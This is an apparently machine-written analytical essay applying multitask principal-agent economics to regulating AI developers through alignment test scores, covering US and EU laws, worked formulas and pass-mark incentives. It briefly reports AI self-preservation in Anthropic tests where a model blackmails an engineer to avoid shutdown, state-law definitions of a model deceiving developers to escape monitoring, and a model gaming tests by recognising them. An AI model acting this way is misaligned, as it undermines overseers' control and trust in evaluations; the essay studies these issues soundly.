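# Regulating AI Developers on Imperfect Alignment Measures: The Multitask Principal-Agent Analysis

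## What regulators want from AI developers and what they can measure

In the economics of incentives, the multitask principal-agent problem arises when one party oversees another's work but can measure only some parts of it. Rewarding the measured parts then changes how much effort goes into the rest, sometimes for the worse. Economists developed the theory mainly with employers and workers in mind, but it is also relevant to governments that want companies to build safe artificial intelligence.

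Alignment is the work of making an AI model behave as its developers and users intend. Researchers have built many tests of it, and regulators have good reason to want them because a test result is easier to check than a company's assurance. But the tests cover only part of what keeps the public safe, and a law that rewards good results may weaken the protections they don't measure.

Suppose a law lets developers release a new model only if it scores at least 90 out of 100 on an official set of alignment tests. A company finishes a model that scores 84. Its safety staff can spend the next two months improving the behaviour the tests cover, until the score reaches 90. Or they can spend that time tightening security around the model and studying a fault they noticed during training, which none of the tests detects. Both options reduce the risk to the public, but only the first allows the company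 to release the model.

### The regulator and the developer

In economists' terms, the regulator is the principal, who wants the work done, and the developer is the agent, who does the work and knows more about it. The terms fit a little loosely because the regulator does not hire the developer, and the developer also answers to customers and investors. But the regulator can grant or withhold permission to sell, impose fines and issue orders to stop, and these powers can influence a company much as pay influences an employee.

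The developer knows things that the regulator does not, such as what went into the training data, which tests the model failed before it passed, and how unreleased models behave. It also makes choices that the regulator cannot see, such as how many people work on a problem and how hard they try. In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations complained that lawmakers had no real view of what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The signatories were lobbying for a law, but the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) supports their complaint, reporting that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article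 in the Washington Examiner, notes that the best-known independent testers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

Legislation can narrow this gap. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill whose July text names Representative Jay Obernolte as sponsor, would give an outside auditor timely access each year to a large developer's records, staff and systems. The developer could still forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. It could also redact trade secrets and details of its risk-prevention mechanisms from what it publishes, though the regulator would receive the full version. Some things stay hidden even with complete access. An auditor can read the minutes of a decision but will find it hard to tell whether a research team that found nothing was idle or unlucky.

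### What alignment measures cover

An alignment measure is any score, test result or indicator meant to show how far a model behaves as intended. Behavioural tests place a model in many prepared situations and count how often it acts properly, such as by refusing to help with a weapon or admitting a mistake. They produce the clearest numbers, so they are the natural basis for a pass mark.

In red-teaming, people or other AI systems attack a model to find conditions under which it misbehaves. The number of faults they find depends on their skill and time as well as on the model. As the Washington Examiner article points out, red-teamers learn a great deal, but nobody can say when they have tested enough to call a system safe.

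Audits cover the company as well as its models. An outside auditor compares what the developer does with what it promised, or with an external standard. The annual audit in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would check whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its own published plan. A separate assessment would cover the quality of that plan.

Incident counts record what has already gone wrong, and they depend heavily on definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The state definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, but the draft's does not. The state laws also count a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which the draft leaves out. A company's total for the same year could therefore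 differ between the state laws and the draft. A company that watches its models closely will also find more incidents than a careless one, so a low count can reflect good behaviour or poor monitoring.

Much of the work that lowers risk doesn't change these numbers, or changes them only years later. This unmeasured safety work includes research on how to control future models, which doesn't improve the score of the model now awaiting release. It also includes internal security, because a model answers test questions the same way whether its weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) are on a well-guarded server or an exposed one. Willingness to delay is even harder to credit. Tests of a finished model don't show that a company stopped a training run, or postponed a launch by three months because an engineer was uneasy. A pass mark may even weaken the case for waiting, since a manager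 can answer the engineer by pointing to the score.

A test at release also comes late for models that a company uses internally first. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories accused developers of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act's July text addresses this by providing for a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

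"Unmeasured" here means not measured under the rule, even if measurement is possible. An experienced inspector may form a sound view of a company's security or caution, but that view affects the company's incentives only if it changes what happens to the company.

### Laws and bills as of December 2026

None of the enacted laws discussed here ties a legal consequence to an alignment score. The proposals before Congress do not appear to either, judging by their texts, their sponsors' statements and press accounts. The opening case therefore describes a hypothetical law.

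| Rule | Standing | What brings a consequence | Score-based trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Enacted | Failures over published safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
| New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Much the same as in California | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Breach of a provider's duties, as the European Commission finds it | No |
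| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Failures over frameworks, audits and reports; a finding that a model is dangerous | No |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in the Senate | Release without official approval | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline and discussion draft | Breach of safety requirements; serious and immediate danger | None reported |

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets AI developers design their own risk management. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), explains that lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. California therefore has developers disclose the evidence behind their methods and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. According to the website TensorFeed, the state attorney general enforces the law, and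 the penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer can thus be penalized for hiding a bad test result, but not for the result itself.

New York and Illinois have followed the same pattern of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which defends it as the right start for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have gone further and barred the release of models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California also considered a stricter bill before SB 53. That bill, SB 1047, would have made developers liable for some harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks across these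 efforts.

The European Union has stronger tools. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, The Next Web, August 2026). These consequences are large, but officials decide when to impose them, and no test score triggers them automatically.

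Support has grown in Washington for letting the government block AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that combined this power with a duty of care for AI firms and would have overridden state AI laws. Three other proposals were under discussion by early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

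Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. That makes it the closest of the three to the imaginary law. It would work like the opening case if the regulator had to approve every model above a pass mark, but not if officials could weigh all the evidence. Schiff wrote in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that independent monitors inside the companies were among the most promising ideas.

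The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would require safety frameworks and incident reports. It would also include civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Transformer, the discussion draft also provides for government evaluators inside companies, liability for some of the harm that models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text in November.

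An older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, came closest to requiring approval before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from putting an advanced system on the market until it met required safety criteria. According to LegisLetter's summary, the Department of Energy would run the tests, and fines would start at $1 million a day. The criteria covered training data, model weights, red-teaming and third-party evaluation, but with no reported pass mark. The purpose stated in the bill's text was largely to give Congress evidence for later rules. The Senate referred the bill to committee in September 2025.

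### Mechanical triggers and discretion

A mechanical trigger is a rule that automatically attaches a fixed legal consequence to a measured result. Discretion is an official's power to weigh all the evidence and decide case by case. Most statutes combine the two, as the U.S. House of Representatives bill of July 2026 does.

Its coverage and registration rules are mechanical. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years. A large developer without a current disclosure statement owes $10,000 for each day of noncompliance. These rules depend on a company's size and paperwork, and it cannot do better on either by neglecting safety research.

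To assess safety itself, the bill would require the largest developers to retain a licensed private assessor, called an independent verification organization, to report at least every six months on whether they had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that phrase as mitigation good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. A catastrophe is a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The assessor would have to judge whether a developer's mitigation is acceptable, because no test can measure it.

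Scores would still matter under such a law. To get a licence, each assessor would have to submit its proposed benchmarks and metrics to the government, and it could lose the licence if models it had verified fell short. Each large developer would set its own risk thresholds and publish its assessment results when it released a model. A poor result might lead to a critical report, a demand for changes or closer attention from officials. Developers would therefore have some reason to favour work that improves published results, though less than if they had to reach a pass mark. Transformer notes that the revised bill, which it credits to Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.

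Economists use "the power of an incentive" to mean how much the agent gains or loses for each unit of measured performance. Under the imaginary law, that power is enormous between 89 and 90, where one point decides whether the company has a product, and zero above 90. Under SB 53, the step from 89 to 90 has no direct legal effect.

Lawmakers could still move towards the pass mark for practical reasons. Judging a developer's safety work takes staff, and a small agency can apply a number more easily than it can contest the developer's own account of that work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of capacity in its comments on a blueprint for federal checks before release. It warns that the requirement would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, which would have to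 keep pace with every frontier release. Developers could also sway regulators who rely on judgment. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for mandatory standards set by government because its signatories do not trust companies to write their own. Anyone who drafts the next law therefore has to decide how strong the consequences for developers should be and what those consequences should depend on.

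## How rewarding one task draws effort from another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how strongly a principal should reward an agent when only part of the agent's work can be measured. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the exam and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, the opponents can be right even if the exam measures basic skills perfectly, and the best reward for a high score can be zero.

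Researchers have since applied the result to AI, often by treating the AI system as the agent and its designer as the principal, as in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026). *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) is closer to the regulator's problem because its agent is an AI lab that directs its effort according to the weights in a benchmark.

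### The model

A developer has two safety tasks. Task 1 improves the behaviour that the official tests cover. Task 2 is unmeasured safety work, such as internal security. The developer puts effort t1 into the first and t2 into the second. (The full model allows any number of tasks.)

The public gains B(t1, t2) from this work, and the developer bears a cost C(t1, t2) in salaries, computing time and delay. C is net of any benefit the developer itself gets from safety, such as a better reputation, so the first units of effort may have a negative cost.

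The regulator sees a score, x = t1 + e, but not t1 or t2 themselves. The term e is random error with an average of zero and a variance of s². Task 2 has no effect on the score. The developer receives a reward of a·x + b. The slope a, called the power of the incentive, is how much one more point is worth to the developer. The constant b is what the developer gets regardless of its score.

Because the score is partly luck, so is the reward, and the developer may dislike that. The number r measures how much. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume normally distributed errors and an exponential utility function, which together make an uncertain reward worth its average minus ½·r times its variance. The variance here is a²·s², so the developer's net gain is:

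a·t1 + b − C(t1, t2) − ½·r·a²·s²

The developer chooses t1 and t2 to make this as large as possible. C1 is the cost of one more small unit of task 1, and C2 is the same cost for task 2. An extra unit of task 1 raises the expected reward by a, so the developer adds effort until C1 = a. An extra unit of task 2 earns no reward, so the developer does only as much as it wants to do anyway, stopping where C2 = 0. If the regulator could reward several tasks, the developer would set each task's marginal cost equal to the slope of the reward for that task.

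In the model, the regulator anticipates these responses and chooses a to maximize the combined gain for both sides, B − C − ½·r·a²·s². The reward cancels out of this sum because whatever the developer receives, someone else gives up.

### The best reward for one measured task

Suppose the regulator raises a slightly, and the developer responds with one more unit of task 1. The public gains B1, the value of an extra unit of measured work. But the extra work may also raise the marginal cost of task 2, by an amount C12. The developer then cuts task 2 until its marginal cost is back to zero. Because that marginal cost changes by C22 per unit of task 2, the cut is C12/C22 units. Each of those units was worth B2 to the public, so one more unit of measured work has a net value of B1 − B2·C12/C22.

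Weighing this value against the developer's cost and the cost of risk gives the best slope:

a = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

The denominator adjusts the reward for luck in the score. C11 is the rate at which the marginal cost of task 1 rises with effort on task 1, and C11 − C12²/C22 is the same rate after the developer has adjusted its effort on task 2. (Some scanned copies of the paper omit the square on C12.) When that rate is high, a given reward draws little extra effort, so exposing the developer to chance is less worthwhile. The denominator is 1 if the score contains no error or the developer doesn't mind risk, and it is never less than 1. Noise can therefore shrink the best reward but cannot change whether a reward is worthwhile.

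How strongly the regulator should reward the score depends on the sign of C12. When C12 is positive, the tasks are substitutes, because more work on one makes the other harder. Rewarding the score then pulls effort out of unmeasured work, so the best slope falls. When C12 is negative, the tasks are complements. Work on one makes the other easier, so the regulator should reward the score more strongly than if only the score mattered. When C12 is zero, the unmeasured task drops out of the formula, and the regulator can ignore it when setting the reward.

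Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that only interactions in the agent's cost enter the formula in this way. Good test behaviour and good security may well protect the public better together than apart, but that affects only the sizes of B1 and B2. It doesn't make the two tasks complements in the agent's cost.

### A worked example

Let the developer's cost be:

C = ½(t1² + t2²) + k·t1·t2 − (t1 + t2)

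The squared terms make each task harder as the developer does more of it. The number k is C12, the interaction between the tasks. The last term represents the developer's own reasons to work on safety.

Take k = 0.5, so that the tasks are substitutes, and assume a score without noise and B1 = 1. The condition for task 1 is t1 + 0.5·t2 − 1 = a, and the condition for task 2 is t2 + 0.5·t1 − 1 = 0. Solving them together gives:

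t1 = (a + 0.5)/0.75

t2 = (0.5 − 0.5a)/0.75

The table shows both efforts at four slopes, and the combined gain, B − C, for three possible values of unmeasured work.

| Slope a | Measured work t1 | Unmeasured work t2 | Gain if B2 = 1 | Gain if B2 = 2 | Gain if B2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 | **3.50** |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | **2.67** | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | **2.17** | 2.50 | 2.83 |
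| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With no reward for the score, the developer does equal amounts of both tasks. When the reward has a slope of 1, the developer does three times as much measured work and no unmeasured work. If unmeasured work is worth twice as much as measured work, this policy makes the gain a quarter smaller than it would be with no reward, though an official who watched only the score would think it a great success.

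The best slope in this example is 1 − 0.5·B2. It is 0.5 when the two kinds of work are equally valuable, zero when unmeasured work is worth twice as much, and −0.5 when it is worth three times as much. A negative slope would penalize a developer for a high score. Legislatures are unlikely to try this, and it would fail anyway if the developer could make its model do badly on the tests without any loss to itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to show that the best practical reward for a desirable activity can be zero, even when the activity can be measured with perfect reliability.

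If k is −0.5 instead, with B2 still at 1, the tasks are complements and the best slope rises to 1.5. Without a reward the developer would do 2 units of each task, and at the best slope it does 4 units of measured work and 3 of unmeasured work. The regulator should reward measured work at more than its own value because each added unit also leads the developer to do half a unit more of unmeasured work.

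Noise makes less difference. With k = 0.5 and B2 = 1, setting r·s² to 1 lowers the best slope from 0.5 to about 0.29. Better tests would let the regulator raise the slope back to 0.5, but would not justify going higher, because measuring task 1 more accurately gives no information about task 2.

### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 gives conditions under which any reward for the measured task does harm. Their example is home remodelling. Builders often finish late, and a homeowner could easily write a punctuality bonus into the contract, yet few do. The homeowner also wants courtesy, attention to detail and good advice, none of which can be measured for a contract, and a builder working for a punctuality bonus would skimp on them. Commercial construction contracts commonly include such terms. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to commercial buyers' ability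 to specify and check quality, but concede another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design midway, which would cancel any deadline.

In this version of the model, an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other, so how burdensome the builder finds the work depends only on total hours. (The worked example would reach this extreme at k = 1.) The proposition also requires that the unmeasured task be indispensable, so that a job done without it is worthless however punctual the builder is, and that the builder be willing to do some work, say 40 hours, without extra pay.

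The proof compares three contracts. Under a fixed wage, the builder works 40 hours and is willing to divide them however the homeowner asks, so the homeowner can get the best mix of speed and care. Under a contract with even a tiny bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed always pays better than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends no time on care and the job is worthless. Under a contract that penalizes punctuality, the builder spends no time on speed. The homeowner could get that same result under a fixed wage by asking for it, and can usually ask for something better, so the fixed wage is the best of the three contracts. This holds even if the builder is risk-neutral and the measure is perfect.

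In AI, the first condition is too strong for everyday harms. A model that refuses to help with fraud protects some people even if its developer does nothing else for safety. The condition is more plausible for catastrophic risks. If thieves can copy a model's weights and remove its refusals, good behaviour on the official tests may offer little protection against the worst uses. Even when substitution is imperfect, or unmeasured work is valuable but not indispensable, the regulator's best reward for measured work may be above zero but well below what that work is worth.

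The second condition, which is easier to overlook, fails if the last term is removed from the cost in the worked example, because the developer then has no reasons of its own to work on safety. It does no unmeasured work at any slope of zero or more, so rewarding the score displaces nothing. The best slope goes back to 1, the full value of the measured work. The case for weak rewards therefore depends on some trust in developers. Anyone who believes that developers do nothing for safety beyond what the law rewards should, in this model, want a strong reward for the score.

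Developers have some reason to do safety work that regulators don't reward. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build on a provider's AI system and bear costs when it fails, so the provider can charge more for a safer system. But customers can pay only for safety they notice, and the paper does not establish how much of the resulting work official tests would miss.

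### From wages to permission

A regulator rewards a company with permission to release a model, lower penalties and lighter scrutiny instead of a wage. The slope a is the money value of the extra reward the company gets for each additional point on its score. The constant b is what the company keeps whatever its score, such as the right to go on selling products already approved.

Permission can act as a wage even without a regulator. In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic hoped this would work as an "internal forcing function" for important safeguards. The company dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that one of its reasons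 was a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would bring costly safeguards or a pause. This incentive affected what the company would report about its models rather than how it divided its effort.

The employment model fits regulation imperfectly in several ways, starting with the shape of the reward. In the model, each extra unit of measured performance adds the same amount to pay, whereas a pass mark concentrates the incentive around one score. Suppose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points and the pass mark is 90. A developer that expects to score 88 has about a 16% chance of passing, and raising its expected score by one point increases that chance to 31%. For a developer that expects to score 95, another point increases the chance of passing by only half a percentage point.

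Cutoffs also encourage agents to manipulate timing. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a salesperson who receives a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If the target is out of reach or already met, the salesperson may hold sales back for the next month. A constant commission removes this incentive because each sale earns the same rate whenever it is made. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed earlier that, under their assumptions, a linear reward is best when the agent can adjust its effort as it watches its results accumulate. A regulator that uses a pass mark therefore faces both the distorted effort described by the multitask model and some problems that a linear reward would avoid.

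Unlike a regulator, an employer also has to set b high enough for the worker to accept the job, which forces it to take account of the worker's costs and risks. A regulator can impose a rule without compensating anyone, and a developer can refuse only by leaving the market or never entering it. The regulator may also care less about a developer's costs than about the public's safety, in which case adding the two together misstates its aim.

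Large companies may be less risk-averse than an individual employee. Holmstrom and Milgrom anticipate this objection and note that similar costs can arise with a risk-neutral agent, for example when the agent can waste resources on manipulating the measure. Proposition 1 also holds without risk aversion.

The model's time scale fits AI development less well. The paper describes the model as suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where results build up from steady effort. The period between two AI releases may be that short, but the benefit of research on controlling future AI models may take much longer to appear, and nobody may ever be able to say which accident it prevented.

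### Whether alignment tests and deeper safety work compete

The usual reason to expect substitution is that tasks compete for scarce resources. In the weeks before a launch, computing time, managers' attention and staff who understand the model are all in fixed supply. Holmström's lecture gives the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as an example. BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and successful exploration is easy to measure. A short delay in repairing a backup system is much harder to see and appears to carry little risk, so the repair is easy to postpone under pressure. Holmström says the incentive was probably one of several contributors to the spill.

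Over a longer period, the constraint on staff time loosens because a company can hire. Security engineers and alignment researchers also have different skills, so they compete more for money and influence over the launch date than for staff time. The strongest competition is probably between improving test results and studying unexplained faults, since the same researchers do both. Willingness to delay is different because a company gives up more by waiting once it has permission to release, regardless of who does the work.

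The two tasks are plausibly complements when they draw on the same knowledge. A team that learns why a model deceives its users can reduce deception both in the official tests and in situations no test covers. Tools that researchers build for one task may also help with the other.

Experiments at Anthropic show that whether improvement on a test carries over to other situations can depend on how the developer trains the model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that put a model in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The starting model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three such tests. Training it on about 30 million tokens (word fragments) of text showing an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned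 about its values lowered it to about 3%, and expanding that set to about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations that were less like the test, in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations matched the test result of the 85-million-token set, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

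The two methods correspond to the two signs of C12 if we treat the tasks as results rather than hours. Training on cases like the test uses up a developer's resources and raises its score with little improvement elsewhere, as with substitutes, while training on advice improves both the score and behavior elsewhere, as with complements. The advice method also needed only about one twenty-eighth of the training text, so even a company that cared only about its score would have reason to use it.

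That is somewhat encouraging for supporters of score-based rules, but researchers had to discover the better method. Kutasov and colleagues began with training close to the test because it was the obvious first step, and a company rushing to reach a pass mark might stop there if its score was high enough. The amount of training text is also a poor guide to total cost, which includes the researchers' time. The broader assessment was itself an automated test of behaviour, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether work on test scores takes effort away from security or makes a company less willing to delay a launch.

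A change in the reward would give better evidence. If a government raised the stakes of an alignment test, researchers could track what happened to developers' security staff, their spending on long-term research and their results on audits that carried no consequences. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* uses a quantity of this type, "item-level improvability", which is how much each item in a benchmark improves when the designer puts more weight on that item or another. In the worked example with substitutes, one unit of extra reward adds 1.33 units of measured work and removes 0.67 units of unmeasured work. A regulator would need real estimates of both numbers, and the second is hard to estimate because the rule does not measure that work. Auditors with access to budgets and staff records could at least find out whether unmeasured work rises or falls.

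Comparing companies at a single moment would be much less informative, because a wealthy or careful developer may have both high scores and good security. The tasks would then look like complements even if each company had to give up some of one to get more of the other.

Holmström's lecture describes two ways to protect a task that is hard to measure if another task competes with it for the agent's time. The principal can reward the hard-to-measure task directly, using whatever poor measure exists, or lower the reward for the competing task. Lowering that reward works better the more strongly the tasks compete, and it is the only option when the hard-to-measure task has no measure at all.

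## When the measure rewards the wrong mix of work

A reward can go wrong even when tasks don't compete with each other. The economist George Baker argued in papers from 1992 and 2002 that a precise measure can still be a bad basis for rewards, because its worth depends on which work it encourages. The simplest version of the argument has two tasks and one score. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit that version to Feltham and Xie (1994).

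### Two tasks and one score

Each unit of task 1 adds f1 to the public's safety and g1 to the developer's score. Each unit of task 2 adds f2 and g2. The true value of the work is f·t = f1·t1 + f2·t2, and the score is g·t = g1·t1 + g2·t2. Both tasks can now raise the score, though perhaps not in proportion to their value for safety. The developer is risk-neutral and has no safety motive of its own. Its cost is ½(t1² + t2²), so doing more of one task doesn't make the other harder.

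If each point on the score earns a reward of a, the developer chooses t1 = a·g1 and t2 = a·g2. A higher slope brings more work, but always in the ratio g1 to g2. The combined gain, value minus cost, is a·(f·g) − ½·a²·|g|², where f·g = f1·g1 + f2·g2 and |g|² = g1² + g2². The slope that makes this largest, as Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, derives it, is:

a = f·g / |g|²

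The gain is then (f·g)² / (2·|g|²). A regulator that could simply dictate the work would choose t1 = f1 and t2 = f2, for an ideal gain of ½·|f|². Dividing one by the other gives the share of the ideal that the best reward achieves:

(f·g)² / (|f|²·|g|²) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows from the same point. *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations* (Thiele, 2007) gives a more general formula that reduces to this one when the agent is risk-neutral and all tasks are equally costly.

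If f = (1, 3) and g = (3, 1), task 2 contributes more to safety, while task 1 contributes more to the score.

| Policy | t1 | t2 | Score | True value | Cost | Gain | Share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 36% |
| Slope 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Slope 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 12 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Ideal work | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

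The best slope is 0.6, and it achieves only 36% of the ideal gain. Raising the slope to 1 lifts the score from 6 to 10 but cuts the gain to 20% of the ideal. Above 1.2, the public would be better off with no reward. The ideal developer and a developer under the best slope both score 6, so a regulator that saw only the score could not tell them apart.

The length of g matters much less than its direction. If g were (2, 6), the score would count both tasks double but in the right proportions, and a slope of 0.5 would achieve the whole ideal gain. The same analysis applies to gaming. Suppose task 2 is teaching an AI system to recognise the official tests, which raises the score as fast as real improvement does but adds nothing to safety. Then f = (1, 0), g = (1, 1), and the best slope achieves half the ideal gain. If each unit of gaming did as much harm as a unit of real work did good, the best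 slope would be zero.

A test's angle varies from company to company, because developers differ in what the tasks cost them. If f and g stay as in the table but task 2 is nine times as costly for one developer, that developer's ideal mix contains much less of task 2, and the same score now achieves 61% of the ideal. Thiele concludes that ranking measures requires specific knowledge of the agent. An employer can use that knowledge when it hires. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) finds that firms do best to pick managers who are biased towards the badly measured parts of the job, and can then reward the well-measured parts strongly. A regulator doesn't have this option, because it can't choose which developers it regulates.

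### Noise and correlation

Better testing, such as more questions, repeated runs or stricter scoring, usually reduces noise. If the developer dislikes risk, noise lowers the share of the ideal gain to cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + r·s²), where r is again the developer's dislike of risk and s² is the variance of the error in the score. Removing the noise raises the second factor to 1 but leaves cos²θ unchanged. In the example, with r·s² = 10, the distorted score achieves 18% of the ideal gain, and removing all the noise would raise that only to 36%. A score with equal noise but the right proportions, g = (1, 3), achieves 50%.

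Some employers seem to treat risk and distortion as separate faults in a measure. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examines bonus contracts for managers of car dealerships, using two indicators of risk, two of distortion and one of how easily a manager could manipulate the measure. The firms appeared to choose the best available measure by these criteria for the main bonus, and its properties helped determine how much weight they gave it. Strong rewards can work well where a measure captures most of the job. Gibbons cites a company that installs car windshields, where output rose after it switched from salaries to piece rates, but he cautions that not all jobs are so narrowly defined and easy to monitor.

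A regulator choosing a test can sensibly check whether past models with high scores also caused less harm, but this correlation doesn't reveal the angle. Suppose safety equals t1 plus a shared factor plus an error, and the score equals t2 plus the same factor plus a separate error. The shared factor might be how well a model understands instructions. If it has a variance of 9 across models, each error has a variance of 1, and all developers have so far done similar work, the correlation between score and safety is 0.9. Yet rewarding the score would produce work only on task 2, which does nothing for safety. Conversely, a score can be an excellent basis for rewards even if its past correlation with safety is zero. This happens when score and safety respond to work in identical proportions, but past developers all did the same work and the errors were unrelated.

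In Gibbons's business example, a division's earnings and its company's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, but a bonus based on earnings still leads managers to neglect the long run. The regulator needs to know how one more unit of each kind of work affects the score and safety. Researchers could test this by taking two copies of the same model, spending an extra month on a different kind of work for each, and comparing the copies on the official test and on some independent evidence of safety. Such evidence is scarce for rare catastrophes, so part of f will remain a matter of judgment.

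### Pass marks

The table uses the earlier pass mark of 90 and assumes that permission to release a model is worth $500 million. It shows what one more point of expected score is worth to the developer when luck moves scores by a standard deviation of 2 points, as before, and what it would be worth if better testing cut the standard deviation to half a point.

| Expected score | Value of one more point (luck of 2 points) | Value of one more point (luck of 0.5 points) |
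|---|---|---|
| 80 | about $1,600 | under $1 |
| 86 | $22 million | under $1 |
| 90 | $96 million | $239 million |
| 95 | $2.4 million | under $1 |

A developer at 95, with a 99.4% chance of passing, could let its test results slip a little to save time. But the rule also leaves it free to do unmeasured safety work if it has its own reasons to.

A developer scoring near the pass mark of 90 has a very strong incentive to raise its score by any means, including gaming. A pass mark also needs a rule about resubmission, because a developer with an expected score of 88 would raise its chance of passing from 16% to 58% by making five attempts, if luck were independent across them.

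For a developer at 80, small improvements are worth almost nothing, but a large one may still be profitable. Getting to 92 would give it an 84% chance of passing, worth $420 million. It will therefore either make the whole improvement or give up on that market, depending on the cost.

More precise tests strengthen the incentive to improve for developers near the threshold and weaken it for those further away. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017), in *Does improved information improve incentives?*, analyse this effect in pay contracts that reward output only above a threshold. If the threshold is high, the agent beats it only with good luck, so removing the luck can weaken the incentive to work, as it can for the developer at 86.

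Pass marks also affect how much risk developers take. A developer expecting 86 has a 2.3% chance of passing. Switching to a training method with the same average result but twice the spread would raise that to 16%. For the developer at 95, doubling the spread would cut the chance of passing from 99.4% to 89%, so it may avoid promising but untried safety methods. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, study agents who can add such randomness at no cost. They find that a linear reward is best if the agent is risk-neutral and its pay cannot fall below some minimum.

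Gibbons reports some of this behaviour in companies. At the food company H.J. Heinz, division managers earned bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, at some cost to the firm. He also cites studies in which supposedly conservative mutual funds took bigger risks because good results attracted new money faster than bad results drove it away. These incentives came from bonus plans and investors, and a regulator with inspectors may be harder to fool.

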